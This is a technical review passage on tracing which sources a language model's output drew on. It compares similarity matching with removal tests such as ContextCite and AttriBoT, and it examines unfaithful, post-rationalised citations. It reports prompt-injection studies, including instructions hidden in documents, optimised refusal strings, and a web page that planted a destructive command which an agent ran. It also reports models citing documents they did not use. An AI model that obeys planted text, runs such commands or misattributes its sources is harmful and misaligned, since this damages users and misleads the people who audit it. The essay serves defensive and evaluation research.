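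The table from Hou and colleagues is consistent with this explanation but does not test it, because window search and line-match differ in the length of the text they compare, how they select that text, and the number of candidates. A proper test would keep line-match unchanged and either shorten the web page or pad the user's prompt with irrelevant sentences. The table also omits the most direct evidence, which is how many "user prompt" and "model" sentences line-match wrongly attributed to the web.

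Some of the figures fit the explanation poorly. Hou and colleagues write that chance matches inflate line-match's web recall, but for two of the three models that recall is the same as window search's. If line-match attributed sentences to the web so readily, it should also have found nearly all the true web sentences, yet it missed 40% of them for gpt-4o-mini. Recall differs between the two methods for only one model, at 0.600 against 0.800, and a single sentence could account for that, because both figures are possible with only five web sentences.

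Window search only partly solves this problem. It compares the best window from each document, and a long page has thousands of windows to choose from, so its best one is more likely to score well by luck than the best one from a short prompt. It helps that step 2 selects windows by their words and step 3 compares them by their sentence embeddings, because a window that wins by luck in step 2 may score badly in step 3. A more direct correction would be to find the best score that the same sentence gets on unrelated pages of the same length, and to accept the page only if it scores clearly higher.

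### What a 72% share measures

In a session that Hou and colleagues recorded, the program labels one sentence as 72% user prompt and 28% model. It labels another as 66% output from a command that lists files and 34% model. If the source enters with full confidence, as new documents do, the 72% is the cosine between the sentence and its best-matching window, and the 28% is 1 minus that cosine. The calculation doesn't examine the model, so the 28% doesn't measure how much the model contributed.

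Three invented cases show how far the remainder can be from the truth.

| What the agent did | Cosine with best window | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a fact from a web page that it also knew from training | 1.00 | 100% web, 0% model |
| Reworded a tool result freely, adding nothing | 0.60 | 60% tool, 40% model |
| Made up a claim on the same subject as a web page | 0.70 | 70% web, 30% model |

The invented claim gets a smaller "model" share than the faithful rewording. Measuring how much a model relied on its memory requires an experiment, such as asking it the same question without the documents.

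The split also depends on the encoder, as thresholds do. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosines from six encoders with people's ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another, yet the *LMLineage* rule would attribute 20% to the model in both cases. Analyzing a finished session again with a different encoder could therefore change how much the agent seems to have relied on its own knowledge.

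The arithmetic also has a gap. A window can cover several input sentences, each with its own record of source and confidence. The rule multiplies each confidence by the cosine and subtracts the sum of these products from 1 to get the model's share. With two fully trusted sentences and a cosine of 0.72, the sum is 1.44 and the model's share is −0.44. The program must merge or rescale the records somewhere, but the paper does not describe how.

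A more modest reading of the 72% is that the link has a 72% chance of being right. This is a claim about calibration, and one can check it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. If a bin holds ten links with a confidence of 0.72 and seven are correct, its gap is 0.02.

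Hou and colleagues report this calibration error for two of the three models. When choosing between user prompt, web and model, window search has an error of 0.452 on gpt-4o-mini's answers and 0.467 on qwen3.8-27b's. When choosing only between any input and the model, its errors are 0.183 and 0.181. Line-match is wrong more often than window search, but its calibration errors on the three-way choice are only 0.099 and 0.090. This is possible because calibration error measures how closely a method's confidence matches its accuracy, so a method that is right 41% of the time has no calibration error if its confidence is always 41%.

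For gpt-4o-mini, window search was right 79% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.21 of the 0.45 error. More than half of the error must come from underconfidence, which low cosines could explain. In the comparison of windows with whole documents, the best windows had a mean cosine of 0.21, so the program's rule would assign the remaining 79% to the model.

Hou and colleagues may be right to conclude that these confidences are uninformative about which source is correct, but a large calibration error can't show it, because scores on the wrong scale can still be in the right order. One encoder in Tacheny's study had an error of 0.354. Tacheny fitted an increasing function that translates its cosines into human ratings, which reduced the error on new pairs to below 0.02 without changing their order. The function works only for the kind of judgement it was fitted to, and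 on two datasets rated under other instructions, the translated scores no longer matched people's ratings. *LMLineage* would need its own function, fitted to labelled links rather than similarity ratings. Even then, 72% would be the chance that a link is correct, not the share of a sentence that came from the source.

The smaller errors in the paper mean little because they come from so few sentences. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier and found that the binned measure still gave substantial errors with samples of 200. Hou and colleagues had 63 and 65 sentences to divide among ten bins. If the confidences were spread evenly, each bin would hold about six, and chance alone would produce an error of about 0.12. The line-match errors are no larger than that and the coarse ones are not much larger,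 but an error of 0.45 is far too big to come from chance.

### Sources several turns back

Agents often restate their own earlier text, so the best match for a sentence may be one the agent wrote three turns ago. *LMLineage* multiplies the older sentence's source shares by the cosine similarity between the two sentences, passes them to the new sentence, and assigns the remainder to the model. If an early sentence is labeled 80% web and 20% model, and a later one matches it at 0.8, the web's share drops to 64% and the model's rises to 36%. Each rewording therefore moves more credit to "model knowledge", even if the agent adds no new information.

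*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces such chains one link at a time. The program finds the earlier turns that best explain a phrase, then repeats the search for each of those turns until it reaches something that the user or the system prompt supplied. In the paper's example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The program traces this claim to the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's health problem and an insurance field in a booking record. A single search over the whole conversation scores the message confirming the cancellation highest, although that message doesn't mention insurance.

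Tang and colleagues tried several ways of scoring the links, including the cosine between sentence embeddings, the removal test *ContextCite*, and attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes a text. The table shows results for 493 phrases from ConFETTI, a set of conversations with tool calls. Link F1 measures how many of the connections between turns are right, and source recall is the share of the original sources that the method found.

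| Scoring method | Link F1, single search | Link F1, step by step | Source recall, single search | Source recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 26.7 | 37.4 | 58.5 | 80.7 |
| Attention | 38.4 | 70.3 | 33.7 | 91.9 |
| Removal (*ContextCite*) | 38.1 | 65.8 | 39.1 | 83.9 |

In a single search, embedding similarity finds more of the original sources than the other two, probably because a booking number looks the same however many turns ago it appeared. It is much worse at reconstructing the route a value took through the session. On longer sessions from another collection, its link F1 was only 14.7 even with step-by-step search, compared with 52.5 for attention. Embedding similarity may therefore be enough for an operator who wants to know where a value came from, but not for one who wants to know at which turn the agent went wrong.

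Language models chose the correct answers for this test by majority vote, and people settled the few cases where the models disagreed widely. Tang and colleagues caution that the scores measure agreement with these answers, not with the model's internal causal graph.

Part of the chain can be traced without estimates. *Tokengeist* uses a fixed rule to link each tool result to the call that requested it, and on ConFETTI this rule accounts for more than half of the gain in link F1 for attention. Saved notes can also be traced more directly if the agent records where they came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, recommends storing the source, the time and the supporting evidence with every note. Without them, a later check can examine only the note's wording. A log can show which page the agent fetched and when it saved a note, so similarity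 is needed only to match a text to the sentence that may draw on it.

### Finding documents the agent no longer needs

*LMLineage* also uses its links to decide what to remove when a prompt gets too long. Agents usually make room by summarising the whole conversation, which can lose important instructions. Hou and colleagues cite an assistant that deleted business emails after a summary left out the instruction not to. Their program instead looks for documents that once had links but have had none for two turns. When these make up at least half of the tokens it is allowed to remove, or exceed a set number of tokens, it replaces them with a summary of one or two sentences. It always leaves user prompts and memory unchanged.

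In a test with ten artificial sessions, the subject changed after the third of six turns, so the program should have marked the first web page as stale by the end. It did so in three sessions, a recall of 0.30. In the other seven, the user's question scored higher than the web page in every comparison during the first three turns, so the page never received a link that it could later lose.

The program never marked the wrong document as stale, but it had few chances to do so. User prompts were exempt, and the second page arrived at turn 4, so it could become stale only if it received a link immediately and then none in turns 5 and 6. Even if each session had been a fair test, zero errors in ten sessions would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

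A document can also influence an agent without affecting the agent's wording. For example, an agent that has read a company policy against deleting emails may obey it without writing any sentence that resembles it. *LMLineage* would then count the policy as unused, and could compress it if the agent had found it in a file rather than in the user's prompt. Similarity is therefore badly suited to recognising instructions not to do something.

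### Using the links after an incident

*LMLineage* works with any model, including one behind an online service, and never runs that model again. In the joined sessions, it took about a second per turn on one GPU. On ordinary processors, the median was 8.7 seconds, and the slowest turn, with 70 sentences and 41 documents, took 168 seconds. The agent doesn't wait for the analysis. Tang and colleagues also found that embeddings were faster. A single search took about 0.05 seconds per phrase with embeddings, compared with 9.5 seconds for *ContextCite* on ConFETTI, because each *ContextCite* search runs the model 64 times.

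Hou and colleagues demonstrate their intended use with an agent that ran a destructive command. Clicking on the offending sentence led to the web page fragment that had planted the instruction. This should work well when the agent repeats the planted text. If the page only advised freeing up disk space and the agent chose the command itself, the page's text and the command might have little in common. The demonstration is a single case, and they leave security outside the scope of their evaluation. They also acknowledge that the labelled set is small, entirely Chinese and still needs independent annotators, and that they have not measured whether removing stale documents harms an agent's work.

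The program's first choice is correct 55% to 63% of the time in joined sessions, so an investigator should not rely on it alone. The program already finds the best window in every document before choosing one, so it could show the investigator all of them in order with almost no extra computation. Reading a dozen short passages is much quicker than reading the whole session, and it gives the investigator a short list of documents to remove when rerunning the turn.

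## Removing the matched sentences to test whether the model used them

Suppose two models are given the museum's annual report and both write, "The museum is asking donors for £2 million to mend its roof." If the source sentence on the cost of the repairs were removed, the first model would almost never write this, while the second would be just as likely to, because it learned about the appeal in training. The cosine between the output and the source depends only on the two texts, so it is 0.81 for both models. Any rule based on it would therefore imply either that both models used the source sentence or that neither did, which is wrong for one of them.

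To find out how often similarity matching identifies the source a model used, researchers need a test that doesn't rely on similarity. The usual test is ablation, in which they remove the source and see what changes.

### Measuring the effect of a removal

The researcher can keep the original response and compute its probability with and without the source, so the model doesn't have to write a new one. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response. To test a single sentence, the researcher multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens, keeping the earlier part of the response in the model's context.

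Here are some invented probabilities for the first model and the roof sentence. The report's four sentences were about visitors (1), donors (2), the cost of the roof (3) and the café (4).

| Sources in the prompt | Probability of the roof sentence |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.50 |
| All but 1, or all but 4 | 0.50 |
| All but 2 (donors) | 0.27 |
| All but 3 (roof) | 0.05 |
| Only 1 and 4 | 0.02 |

The simplest way to score the sources is leave-one-out, which removes each source in turn and records the fall in the natural logarithm of the sentence's probability. Source 3 scores log(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, which means that the sentence is a tenth as likely without it. Source 2 scores 0.62, and the other two score 0. A score of 0.69 would mean that the sentence became half as likely.

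Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same quantity to judge any method that ranks sources, including cosine similarity. Their top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* sources that the method ranks highest:

$$\text{drop}_k=\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C_{-k},Q)$$

Here *R* is the response or the sentence under test, *Q* is the question, *C* is the full set of sources and $C_{-k}$ is what remains after the removal. A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. In the example, cosine similarity ranks source 3 first, at 0.81, and source 2 second, at 0.80. This ranking gives a drop of 2.30 for *k* = 1 and 3.22 for *k* = 2, the largest drops any ranking could produce. An encoder that ranked the visitor sentence first would give a drop of 0 for *k* = 1.

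### ContextCite and random removals

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every source. The Wikipedia articles in one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, TyDi QA, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872. *ContextCite* needs fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once. In each run, it keeps or drops every sentence at random with equal chances and records the probability of the response. It then fits a linear model to the results:

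$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

The value $v_i$ is 1 if source *i* was in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ becomes the source's score. The left-hand side, the logit, can take any value, so effects can keep adding up, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The roof example fits this form almost exactly, with *b* = −4 and weights of 1 for the donors, 3 for the roof and 0 for the rest. With both the donor and roof sources present, the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.50.

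The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few source sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low, since in theory the runs needed grow in proportion to the number of sources that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one of the paper's examples, 32 runs were enough for a 98-sentence text on the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences were mainly responsible for the response. The same runs can be reused for every other statement in the response.

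A top-*k* drop tests only the highest-ranked sources. The second measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests all of the scores together. For each of several random removals, it adds up the scores of the sources that remain and treats the sum as a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, so 1 means that the scores put all the removals in the right order. For *m* removals without ties, it is

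$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a removal's two ranks. Four removals are enough to see how it works:

| Sources kept | Actual probability | Sum of *ContextCite* weights | Sum of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.61 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.27 | 3 | 2.22 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.21 |
| 1, 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.41 |

The weights rank the removals in the right order, so their LDS is 1. The cosines rank the first removal third, behind the two that keep more sentences. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the cosines' LDS is 1 − 36/60, or 0.40.

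The cosines do badly here even though they identified the two most important sources. Even the café sentence has a cosine of 0.69, so the sum depends mostly on how many sentences remain. Subtracting 0.70 from every cosine would raise the LDS to 1 without changing the ranking of the sources, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the cosines as they are. The problem is smaller for encoders that give unrelated sentences cosines near 0, but the top-*k* drop is still the fairer test of similarity.

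### How similarity compares

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about a Wikipedia article, HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN/DailyMail contains news articles to summarise. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated the responses. The researchers compared *ContextCite* with leave-one-out, attention, gradients and the cosine similarity between Sentence-BERT embeddings of each source sentence and the statement.

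With 32 runs, *ContextCite* matched or beat all the other methods on both measures. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. The comparison favors *ContextCite* because it learns its weights from the kind of removal that the measures use. This makes the size of its lead less informative, but similarity's weaker results still count against it, because "use" here means the effect of a removal.

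*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports separate figures for similarity, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the encoder. The results below for summaries and key lookup are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | News summaries, log-probability drop | Key lookup, accuracy | Wikipedia answers, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.46 | 57.8% | 0.094 |
| Hidden-state matching | 0.72 | 91.0% | 0.178 |
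| *ContextCite*, 8 runs | 0.88 | 82.8% | 0.329 |
| *ContextCite*, 64 runs | 1.38 | 100% | 0.405 |
| *TokenShapley* | 1.01 | 100% | 0.417 |

Removing the sentences that embedding similarity picked made a summary about 1.6 times less likely, while removing those that *ContextCite* picked with 64 runs made it about 4 times less likely. *ContextCite* beat similarity on every task even with only eight runs.

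The key lookup is a particularly clean test because the model can't have learned the answer in training. The prompt lists randomly generated pairs of keys and values, and the model has to give the value of one key, so there is no doubt about which pair it used. Embedding similarity still missed that pair 42% of the time. But random strings are hard for an encoder trained on ordinary language, and a plain text search would have found every pair.

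The Wikipedia column measures whether a method's top five sentences include the ones people had marked as the answer, so it doesn't directly test which sentences the model used. Similarity found 10.7% of the marked sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used articles from this dataset that average 103 sentences, and five random picks from an article that long would find about 5%. The result is so close to chance that I suspect a problem with the set-up as much as with the method.

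The set-up has a weakness, because Xiao and colleagues describe comparing each source with one embedding of the whole response, whereas Cohen-Wang and colleagues embedded each statement separately. A single vector for a whole summary mixes its claims together. It also gives every phrase in an answer the same best source, which may be why similarity scored only 53% on QuoteSum, where answers combine phrases from different passages. On the search-engine answers that Phukan and colleagues used, similarity found the right passage 70% of the time, about as often as hidden-state matching did when Xiao and colleagues ran it with Llama (71%). Similarity therefore seems to come closest to other methods at picking a passage and to fall furthest behind them at finding individual sentences.

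*TokenShapley* matches each token of the response to the sources without removing anything from the model's prompt. It looks for places where the preceding words have a similar vector and the next token is the same. It divides the credit among those places by Shapley values, which average how much each one adds to every possible combination of the others. On summaries by Mistral-7B, its drop was 1.33, not far below the 1.48 of *ContextCite*. Matching can therefore recover much of what a removal test finds if it compares short stretches of text and requires the exact word.

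Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a removal test on SHAP, the method that Klitzke had wanted to apply to language models. Their paper, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, extends SHAP and a related method, LIME, to long inputs and generated text. They evaluated the resulting framework, MExGen, on summaries and question answering, using automatic measures and human judges. They report that its explanations can be more faithful than the available alternatives, including the models' explanations of their own answers, which suggests that removing sources is a better test of which ones a model used than asking it.

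### Causes that do not resemble the answer

Similarity is probably least reliable for identifying what the model used when the source text is an instruction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents and checked whether *ContextCite* ranked them as the main source of the response. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and for 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini.

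A third set of attacks used short strings that an algorithm had optimised to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article. *ContextCite* ranked the string first 85% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not report how similarity search did on these attacks, but it would probably do worse, because such a string needn't share any words or meaning with the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that".

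In one of the misses, involving an article on Tupper Lake in New York, *ContextCite* attributed the refusal to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues count this as a failure, but they note that the model refuses to discuss that sentence even without the attack, so the test may have found a second real cause.

Removal can also help check whether an answer is right. If the sources that led to a statement don't support it, the model has probably misread something, as it misread the council minutes about the museum. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the top sources for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than giving the model all the sources again. They did not try this with sources chosen by similarity,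 so some of the gain may come from having less text to read.

### The case for similarity

Measuring similarity requires only the two texts, whereas a removal test of this kind requires many runs of the model and the probability it gives to a fixed response, which an online service may not provide. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that *ContextCite* takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel. *SAFE* (2025), a system that attributes each sentence while the model is still generating text, uses embeddings because they are simple and give a strong baseline. Its simplest version links every sentence to the closest reference. This is efficient and gives strong results, but it can't link a sentence to two references or recognise one that should have none.

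When an answer copies or closely paraphrases one sentence of the prompt, similarity and removal will often identify the same sentence, so running the model again without each sentence adds little. But a high cosine similarity doesn't show whether a particular answer is one of these cases.

The argument from cost has become weaker, though. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, approximate leave-one-out more than 300 times faster than computing it exactly, by combining several shortcuts:

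- A model reads from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't affect anything it computed for the text before that sentence. Reusing those results saves about half of the computation in theory and made the test 1.6 times faster in practice.
- The program first removes whole paragraphs and then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On HotpotQA, the effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time.
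- A smaller model from the same family stands in for the large one. The effects measured on an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those measured on the 70-billion-parameter version. With 1 billion parameters, the correlation was still 0.88.
- A small model can also discard unimportant sources, leaving the large model to test the rest.

Liu and colleagues tested these shortcuts on about 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering datasets. They measured how well each method recovered the sources with unusually large leave-one-out scores, and included cosine similarity from a small sentence encoder for comparison. For responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, *AttriBoT* was the most accurate method for a given computing time across a wide range of times, and it could take less time than the embeddings did. This must depend on the implementation, since the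 sentence encoder is itself a small model. The fastest settings took a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response. On HotpotQA, where people had marked the important sentences, a 300-fold speed-up reduced agreement with their marks by only about 10%.

The stand-in model makes removal tests possible for a model behind an online service, because an open model can score the closed model's answer. But a stand-in from a different family gave somewhat less accurate results. Using any stand-in also brings back part of the original problem, because it computes the same scores for a given answer whichever model wrote it, so it can't tell the two models in the roof example apart. The high correlations suggest that models in the same family, which learn from similar data, rarely differ in this way. Such differences may matter more between families.

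*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents another way to reduce computation, for those who can inspect the model. Its method, AT2, learns from earlier removals which of a model's attention heads, the components that draw information from preceding tokens, best predict the effect of removing a source. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring the sources of a new response then takes less than half as long as a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each response.

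A practical compromise is to use an encoder to find the ten closest sentences and remove only those, one at a time. This takes ten runs instead of 166 for an average TyDi QA article. It would work well for facts but badly for instructions, because an instruction may not be among the ten.

### When removal misleads

A removal test can miss a source if another source contains the same information. Suppose the annual report states the cost of the roof twice. Removing either sentence leaves the other, so the probability stays at 0.50 and leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, although the model relied on the figure. Random removals work better because both copies are missing in a quarter of the runs. With enough runs, a linear fit gives each copy a weight of about 1.5, half the weight of the single sentence. But the weight shrinks quickly with more copies, and each of five copies would get only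 about 0.19. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to become unreliable in such cases.

The top-*k* drop has the same problem. If similarity correctly ranks one of the two copies first, the drop for *k* = 1 is 0. For *k* = 2 the drop is no longer 0, because identical sentences have identical cosines and the test removes both copies. Measurements on repetitive documents with a small *k* may therefore make similarity look worse than it is.

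Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the prompt before testing it, since search results often repeat each other. An encoder can help by comparing the source sentences with each other, so that near-copies can be grouped and removed together. A person should check the groups first, because a sentence and its negation may be grouped together.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. If a text introduces John, then Charlie, and then describes where "he" travels, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes John the traveller. The model's answer may then change because of this new false statement, not because the model used the deleted sentence. Removing larger segments makes this less likely but locates the source less precisely.

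Random removal also drops about half of the sentences, which produces prompts unlike anything a user would write. The model may behave differently on these fragments than on the full text. Leave-one-out stays much closer to the original prompt but misses sentences that duplicate each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared weighting all removals equally with SHAP's weighting, which gives more influence to runs that keep or drop nearly everything. Equal weighting found more influential sources, especially with few runs. Users can also check an individual case by setting aside some removals and testing whether the fitted weights predict their effects. A low LDS on those removals suggests that the scores are unreliable.

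Removing the source can also fail to reveal its influence when one generated statement follows from an earlier one. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. Testing the second sentence removes the source but leaves the first sentence in place, so the model can still work out the age, and the source appears to have no effect. Tracing one step at a time, as *Tokengeist* does, would lead from the age to the birth year and then to the source.

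Removing a source may also have little effect because the model had already learned the fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) notes that existing methods give each segment a single score, which doesn't separate the segment's influence from that of the model's prior knowledge.

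## When the model already knew the answer

A model can cite a supporting document that it did not use to produce its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). In their example, a model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany finds a document that agrees and cites it.

Wallat and colleagues know of no single test for whether a cited document influenced the answer, so they check for things that should be true if it did. For example, adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

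### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and a search program supplied five passages for each. Command R+ first predicts which documents are relevant, then predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and finally writes one with citations. Each citation is attached to a short phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".

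The researchers took a phrase the model had cited, added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the model again. The phrase "Emperor penguin" alone is not a claim, so the altered document still did not support the answer.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Model then cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 57% |
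| Document the model cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The abstract states the highest of these figures as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment measured something narrower. The second answer was often worded differently, and the old phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% is 116 of 936 cases, and 936 is 70% of 1,344, so the percentages apparently leave out every case in which the phrase did not return. Including those cases would reduce the 57% to between 36% and 40%. The researchers also planted a phrase in every case, so the figure estimates how often a planted phrase leads to a citation, not how often Command R+, given an unaltered prompt, cites a document it did not use.

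The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The document the model originally cited was still in the prompt, so the model may have taken the answer from there and put the citation in the wrong place. A model could also pass the phrase-planting test through pure post-rationalisation, by recalling an answer from memory and citing the correct document both times.

### A repetition with a control

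In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end each sentence with exactly one citation. They then took four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again.

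In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

Their main improvement is a control, which runs the same prompt without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

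$$P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

The control rate is zero by design for a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model always picks the most probable token, so it repeats its original answer. Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate for passages borrowed from another question, and the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

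The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that were already cited. Without that control, the 79% to 90% rate at which Qwen cited the altered passage would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. If only a citation on the right sentence counts, the effect is 11% to 20%.

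Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to search makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the agents mainly for correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan used about 500 questions from each of the four datasets. The table shows how often a citation moved to a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited before.

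| Dataset | Source of passages | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Across the three Wikipedia datasets, 145 of Qwen's 1,123 citations were unfaithful, or about one in eight. The rate was roughly one in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, which is the figure Khan and Bhuyan give for the Wikipedia results overall, and one in eleven on QAMPARI. On the web passages, it was only one in 35, but the answers there were also longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of answer length from that of the passage source.

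The agents generally did no better than the model they were trained from. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth. The lack of a consistent improvement is unsurprising because the agents' training did not reward correct citations. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, as they had been trained to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen.

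### Why one study found 57% and the other 14%

The control does not explain the gap, because its rate is zero for documents that the answer had not cited. Leaving out cases explains part of the gap. Khan and Bhuyan had good reason to count every case, because the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even with nothing planted, so their return does not show whether the planting worked. But the Command R+ figure would still be at least 36% if it included every case.

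The citation formats also differ. In Wallat and colleagues' examples, one phrase can have several citations, so an altered document could be cited alongside the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original to be cited. The documents differ too. In Wallat and colleagues' work, Command R+ had classified the uncited documents as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited.

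For random documents on Natural Questions, the two studies have nearly the same results, 12% and 11%. A difference in model or citation format should have affected these results too, so the agreement suggests that much of the gap comes from which documents received the planted words. However, neither study varied one factor at a time.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that a citation that follows the planted words may be faithful, because the model had to answer from the passages and the altered passage now contained those words. They have not checked the flagged cases by hand. Abbas and colleagues' estimate of how many claims came from memory is closer to what a reader of ordinary answers would want to know.

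### From written citations to similarity links

Both experiments test citations that a language model wrote. The problem also affects links that a separate program adds to a finished answer. Wallat and colleagues call such links "unfaithful to the model by design".

The percentages do not carry over, because an encoder would react differently to planted words. If it embeds whole passages of 100 tokens, the four words about Heath Ledger would probably change the cartoon passage's vector very little, and the article on Ledger would still rank first. If the program splits passages into sentences, the planted fragment may become its own segment and could then score higher than the article's sentence, which also mentions the director and the year. A token matcher would match all four words perfectly. Anyone who runs such a program can measure this by planting words in the sources and recomputing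 the links, without running the language model.

A model's own citations might be more informative than embedding matches, because the same model produced the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied where citations originate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to follow its answer with an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or with a full stop.

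The model's internal representation of the word "Uganda" in the question depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda, and swapping this representation between the runs could restore or break the citation. The representation of the answer was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss could also restore over 90% of missing citations by making the relevant components 1.2 times stronger, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside answering and relies heavily on matching names.

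If so, a model's own citation has more in common with a similarity link than its users would expect. But the unhelpful documents in this experiment apparently lacked both the name in the question and the answer, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the model would also cite a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The experiments also cover only one model, and the internal analysis used questions with a single sentence structure.

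### When the prompt repeats what the model has learned

When a model already knows the answer, removing a passage should reveal that the model did not need it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines how attribution methods behave in this situation. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models further on cybersecurity texts to compare each model before and after it learned the material. With no documents in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42% to 77%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 54% to 97%.

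For each of 1,987 questions, the researchers built a prompt from six passages, three from the texts used in the extra training and three from other texts. They tested four methods. *ContextCite*, *AttriBoT* and TracLLM use changes in the response's probability, while *TokenShapley* compares hidden states. TracLLM narrows its search by repeatedly splitting the context in half.

One test measures whether a method ranks the passages in the same order before and after the extra training. Its score is the rank-biased overlap:

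$$\text{RBO}=(1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge 1}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d$$

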